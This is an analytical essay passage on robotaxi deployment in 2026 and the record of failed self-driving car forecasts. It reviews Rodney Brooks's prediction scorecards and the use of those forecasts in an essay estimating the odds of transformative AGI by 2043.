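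Waymo became available in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026). In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas on the same day. Holt's count includes some cities where people had to wait for an invitation. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list rode between February and August 4, when the service opened to everyone, according to *From the road* (2026), a series of short Waymo posts. Waymo announced that the service opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14.

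Tesla is well behind Waymo. Across the country, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter, while Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week. Musk has still declared that the competition "was never a real contest". He was commenting on a chart for Austin, where Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles in a week with no safety monitor on board, against a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo. Electrek's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) points out that the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for the spring.

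Tesla's taxis serve parts of six US metropolitan areas, and in the San Francisco Bay Area they still have a safety driver. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles by a crowd-sourced count. Some are Cybercabs, two-door cars without a steering wheel or pedals, which run in Austin and Dallas and are due in Miami on December 10.

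Zoox, which Amazon owns, also has the kind of vehicle that Fields promised for 2021, with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026), Zoox was to start charging for rides in Las Vegas on August 10, 2026, after the US road-safety regulator exempted it from the rules that require human controls. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. By mid-November Zoox was also carrying selected riders in San Francisco and testing in Miami, Austin and Atlanta, according to Herger's *Zoox Begins Tests in Atlanta* (2026).

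In China, the largest published figures come from Baidu, where Ng worked when he made his forecast. Its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, was in 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometers autonomously in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's results. Waymo drove more than that in California alone, 33.3 million miles or about 54 million kilometers. The 30 cities include places where Baidu is only testing, such as London and Hong Kong. In Dubai, it runs a commercial service with no driver on board, and it doubled its fleet there during the quarter. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis, and WeRide operates the ones in Abu Dhabi.

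### Three forecasts still open

Kalanick forecast that Uber's fleet would be driverless by 2030, but Uber no longer develops self-driving cars. One of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and in December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invest $400 million in the company. Uber now offers rides in other companies' driverless cars, including Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta. It would have to replace millions of human drivers in four years to meet the forecast.

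Hartwig expected truly autonomous cars to "populate" US roads between 2028 and 2032. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and at its spring 2026 pace Waymo would account for about 6 miles in every 100,000. Whether Hartwig is right will depend on how fast that share grows and how many autonomous cars count as "populating" the roads.

The IEEE's forecast has the latest date, 2040. Taken literally, its "up to 75%" of vehicles covers any share from zero to 75%. Reaching about 75% would mean replacing most cars on the road within 14 years with a kind that no private buyer can get yet.

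## How the list came to be used as evidence

People first used the list to find out when driverless cars would arrive. In mid-2014, when it had eight of its eventual 26 entries, a contributor to an online forum recommended it as a good summary. The contributor concluded from it that the first commercial driverless car would come between 2018 and 2030, and mass adoption between the early 2020s and 2040. The post also warned that an early date could win a carmaker press coverage and perhaps a higher share price, and that the dates were so far off that nobody was likely to hold the company to one. The contributor therefore put more trust in forecasts from engineers' associations. That judgment is still hard to check twelve years later, because the forecast from one such association, the IEEE, is for 2040.

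### Brooks's slide

Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, turned the list into a scorecard. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, explains that he made a slide for his talks from a snapshot of the page dated March 27, 2017, leaving off a couple of entries that didn't fit. Thin red arrows pointed to dates that had passed. Fatter orange arrows pointed to forecasts whose speakers had since named a later date or publicly lost confidence, as Daimler did in November 2019 when its new chief executive announced a "reality check" on self-driving cars.

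Brooks (2023) writes that the slide partly prompted him to publish his own dated forecasts on January 1, 2018. He has reviewed those forecasts every January since, and from 2020 on he also used the reviews to update the slide. He gave totals in three of the reviews.

| Scorecard | Forecasts on the slide | Due | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 21 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2022 | 23 | 17 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 20 | 18 | 0 |

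Brooks's totals don't match, and he doesn't explain why. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) expected three more forecasts to come due that year, bringing the total to 15 of 21. A year later, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) gave 17 of 23. He may have switched from counting forecasts to counting dates, which would add exactly two to both figures, since the headlines for nuTonomy and for Musk's 2015 forecast contain two dates each. The 20 in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) fits neither method and is probably a mistake. These differences don't affect his result, which is zero every time.

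The slide also makes the forecasts look slightly worse than the page does, because it leaves out three that pass on the lenient reading. Brooks wrote in 2021 that after that year nothing would come due until 2024, so his slide can't have included Rattner's forecast for 2022 or Musk's for 2023. Huang made his forecast after the snapshot.

Brooks gets zero where the lenient reading gives ten because he doesn't count a car as driverless if a person elsewhere can help it. He already held this view in 2020, when Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public and he refused to count it because Waymo still had remote overseers. He also rejected the pandemic as an excuse for missed dates. He argued that forecasts turn out too optimistic because forecasters underestimate how much can go wrong, and Covid was one more thing that went wrong. This seems right, since anyone who names a date for a product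 is also betting on the market, the regulators and the company's finances.

In a 2019 post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks had already connected the delay in self-driving cars with the prospects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Brooks (2025) advised readers to think of the slide, and recognize that they "have seen this movie before," when they see forecasts that language models will soon take large numbers of jobs, or that humanoid robots will soon be cheap and able to learn any manual task.

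People well outside robotics have read the scorecards. Hiltzik (2024) wrote in the Los Angeles Times, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, that Brooks's own predictions had "held up very well", and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) devoted a blog post to the part on self-driving cars.

### Thirty-one forecasts in an essay about AGI

The most ambitious use of these forecasts is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. They graded 31 forecasts of self-driving cars made between 1940 and 2023, marking 27 as "overoptimistic" and the other four, whose deadlines had not yet passed, as "unknown". Three of those four have since failed by the same standard, and only Kalanick's forecast for Uber is still open.

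Their table includes 16 of the list's 26 entries, in 15 rows because they merged the two from Nissan. They probably worked from the page or a copy of it, since they spell Mobileye as "MobilEye", as Hars did. They give Brin's date as 2017, where the list has 2018, and they date the Secretary of Transportation's forecast to 2010, five years before Foxx made it. The remaining rows include five forecasts from 1940 to 1973 and eight by Musk, none of which is on the list.

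They left out both of the list's Musk entries and those for the IEEE, Continental, Hartwig, Zetsche, Toyota, Holman, Nair and nuTonomy. On the lenient reading, the entries they left out did much better than the ones they used:

| | Met | Missed | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 entries in their table | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 entries left out | 6 | 2 | 2 |

There is no reason to think they picked out the failures. They assumed that many of the speakers meant cars that were widespread or for sale, and under that assumption the omitted forecasts that had come due by then would have failed too. They acknowledge in a note under the table that without this assumption, tests and pilot taxi services might make some of the forecasts true.

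They traced the overoptimistic forecasts to two problems with driving, and did not conclude that experts are always too optimistic. The first is that a car that drives well in a demonstration still has to cope with many rare situations, and people who see the demonstration underestimate how long that takes. The second is that driving is slow to learn by trial and error. The program AlphaZero could play 44 million games against itself in nine hours, because a computer can play a game and check who won at almost no cost. A self-driving company has to send out real cars with test drivers, and a simulator is useful only to the extent that it models the road accurately. They think many other valuable tasks share both problems.

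The self-driving forecasts have little effect on the conclusion of "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". The paper estimates a 0.4% chance of AGI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost by 2043. It gets this figure by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. The table of car forecasts supports the first, a 60% chance that somebody invents the necessary algorithms. The point about slow learning bears on the second, a 40% chance that AGI systems can learn faster than people do. Raising the first to 100% would lift the result only to 0.7%, and raising both would lift it to 1.7%. Most of the paper's pessimism comes from the other eight steps, such as the cost of computing and the risk of war, so it would remain even if a reader rejected the whole history of self-driving forecasts.

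A commenter on the essay's forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, questioned the inference from self-driving cars to AGI. The commenter argued that people learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within tens of hours by drawing on other skills, and that AI systems could do the same. If so, slow progress in learning to drive would not have to delay AI's progress on other tasks.

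*Self driving car bets*, a 2023 essay, raises a different objection. In 2016 the writer bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would serve ten US cities by July 2023, and lost. People working on the cars had tended to think that even a 30% chance was too high. But the AGI researchers the writer respected most thought a 30% chance of world-transforming AI by 2033 was too low. The delay to self-driving cars made the writer more cautious about AI in general, but not enough to lower that estimate below 30%.

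While chief executives were publicly promising driverless cars by 2020 or 2021, some of the people building them privately doubted that driverless car services would be common by 2023. This makes it harder to treat the list as a record of expert opinion, since it may reflect what companies announced more than what their engineers believed.

### Who ends up on a list like this

A company that declines to name a date doesn't get an entry. Hars wrote of Toyota's "long-standing reluctance" about autonomous driving, but Toyota is on the list only because it finally announced a product for 2020. The list omits Ford's refusal in January 2016 to give a time frame, but includes its two forecasts for 2020 and its promise for 2021. An average of the entries therefore reflects only companies that were willing to commit themselves in public, which were probably the more hopeful ones.

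The table in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay is selective in further ways. Musk accounts for 8 of the 31 rows. Brooks wrote in 2025 that Musk had predicted the same milestone for the following year 11 years in a row, so one person's repeated forecasts could supply many rows. Another row, from 1973, gives the view of the 25% of AI experts in a survey who expected self-driving cars by 1993. It omits the other 75%, who presumably did not.

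A good reply is that the list quotes the heads of Ford, BMW, Nissan, Daimler, Tesla and Uber rather than relying on obscure enthusiasts. Together, these companies had enormous engineering staffs and could move billions of dollars based on their forecasts. If investors and city planners heard mostly from hopeful companies, those companies' errors were the ones that mattered to them. But this supports a rule about how to read press releases, and it is a weaker guide to forecasts by people who were asked for their opinion whether or not it was exciting.

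### Forecasters with nothing to sell

If salesmanship explains the early dates, people with no car to sell should have made better forecasts. The list offers some support for this, since its two longest horizons came from an engineers' association and an insurance executive. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table includes a 2016 forecast for 2020 by the standing committee of AI100, Stanford University's long-term study of AI. That four-year horizon equals the median for the carmakers and technology companies on the list in its later years.

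Anonymous readers were hopeful too. In the 2014 forum discussion, one predicted that by 2025 a ride in an electric driverless taxi would cost less than the gasoline for the same trip, if regulators allowed it. Another guessed that autonomous vehicles would become a significant part of city traffic in nine years, with a standard deviation of about 18 months. Assuming a bell curve, that implies only about a 2% chance of it taking until after mid-2026. It has arguably happened in San Francisco, but it plainly hasn't in most cities.

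The forum reader's guess is more useful than anything on the list for measuring overconfidence, because it came with a margin of error. Overconfidence means being surer than your record justifies, so it can only be measured if the forecaster says how sure he is. An executive who privately gave his date a 30% chance and then missed it was not overconfident, though he may have been misleading. The forum reader's margin of error was too small, but this is a single case, from somebody who liked the idea of driverless taxis.

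Incentives and enthusiasm are hard to separate. Brooks calls another motive "Fear Of Being A Wimpy Techno-Pessimist And Looking Stupid Later", and he thinks it combines with the fear of missing out to make people follow the herd. A professor or forum reader who owns no shares can feel both fears.

### One miss or thirteen

Herding also makes the misses weaker evidence. Suppose each of the thirteen company promises that have come due had a 70% chance of success. If they had been independent, the chance that all thirteen would fail would be about one in six million, and the 70% figure would not be believable. If instead they all depended on the same advance in machine vision arriving on time, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of thirteen failures would be 30%.

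The forecasts were surely neither fully independent nor fully dependent on one another, but I think the promises of 2015 to 2017 were closer to dependent. The companies relied on similar sensors and software, read about one another's dates, and competed for the same partners. Brooks's "18 of 20" may therefore amount to closer to two or three separate lessons than eighteen.

The scoring is also open to challenge, because none of the speakers agreed to a test beforehand and each grader has to choose one. Allyn-Feuer cites his 2016 prediction that Level 4 cars "would not be commercialized or near commercialized by 2021" as evidence of his forecasting skill, and he scores it as correct. But Waymo had been selling driverless rides near Phoenix since October 2020. He can defend his score by requiring something larger than a suburban taxi service. That would be consistent, since many of the carmakers'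 forecasts count as failures only under the same standard, but the standard favors him in both cases.

Brooks has since loosened his rule for what counts as driverless. His mid-year post *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks 2026) retired his long tables and reconsidered his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He had meant cars with no human help at all. He now counts services like Waymo's, which makes the forecast easier to refute, and he still expects to be right. Under this rule, some of the zeros on the slide would become hits.

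### Forecasts that were too slow

Brooks benefited from his strictest test when he judged one of his own forecasts. In 2018 he wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he granted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not count himself wrong, because people still help the cars remotely and because the cars stop in fewer places than a human driver would. He files such cases under "hemming and hawing". A year and two dozen rides later, he was still complaining that Waymo rarely dropped him right at his house.

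I think most passengers would call this forecast a miss, because they can order a car with nobody in it and ride across the city. An executive who had predicted that service for 2024 would have a strong claim to a hit, so the same evidence should count against a forecaster who said 2032.

Brooks's forecast about 50 cities looks much safer. Waymo had promised to go from five cities to ten in 2026 and was in 14 by September, by the more generous count, but it would have to more than triple that in 2027 to reach 50. He expected a good service in one place later than it arrived, but was apparently right about how long it would take to spread. Brooks stresses that research, hype and large-scale deployment move at different speeds, and that people go wrong when they draw conclusions about one from another.

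The form of Brooks's forecasts also helps him in a field where most things arrive late. Most of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so a delay can't refute them as it can the carmakers' forecasts of a car "by" a given year. Brooks is fairly open about this. He has asked whether he deserves credit for predicting that dedicated freeway lanes for driverless cars wouldn't come soon, when it turned out that nobody was working on them. He also counts several of his dates as too optimistic. In 2018 he thought electric cars might reach 30% of US car sales in 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%.

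Some things have gone faster than he expected. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions, and by January 2026 the total was 582. He had made no forecast about the number of launches, but he lists it as his big surprise.

Investors were also too pessimistic about self-driving cars in 2022, after carmakers had been too optimistic in 2016. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed to investors who were giving up. Valuations of self-driving start-ups had fallen 81% in the two years to October 2022, and even Waymo was worth only $30 billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that "no one is better positioned to predict the success of self-driving AI" than the companies and their investors, although a page earlier they had listed some two dozen failed forecasts, many of them by such companies. Brooks reported that by the start of 2026 Waymo was considering a sale of shares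 at a valuation of about $100 billion.
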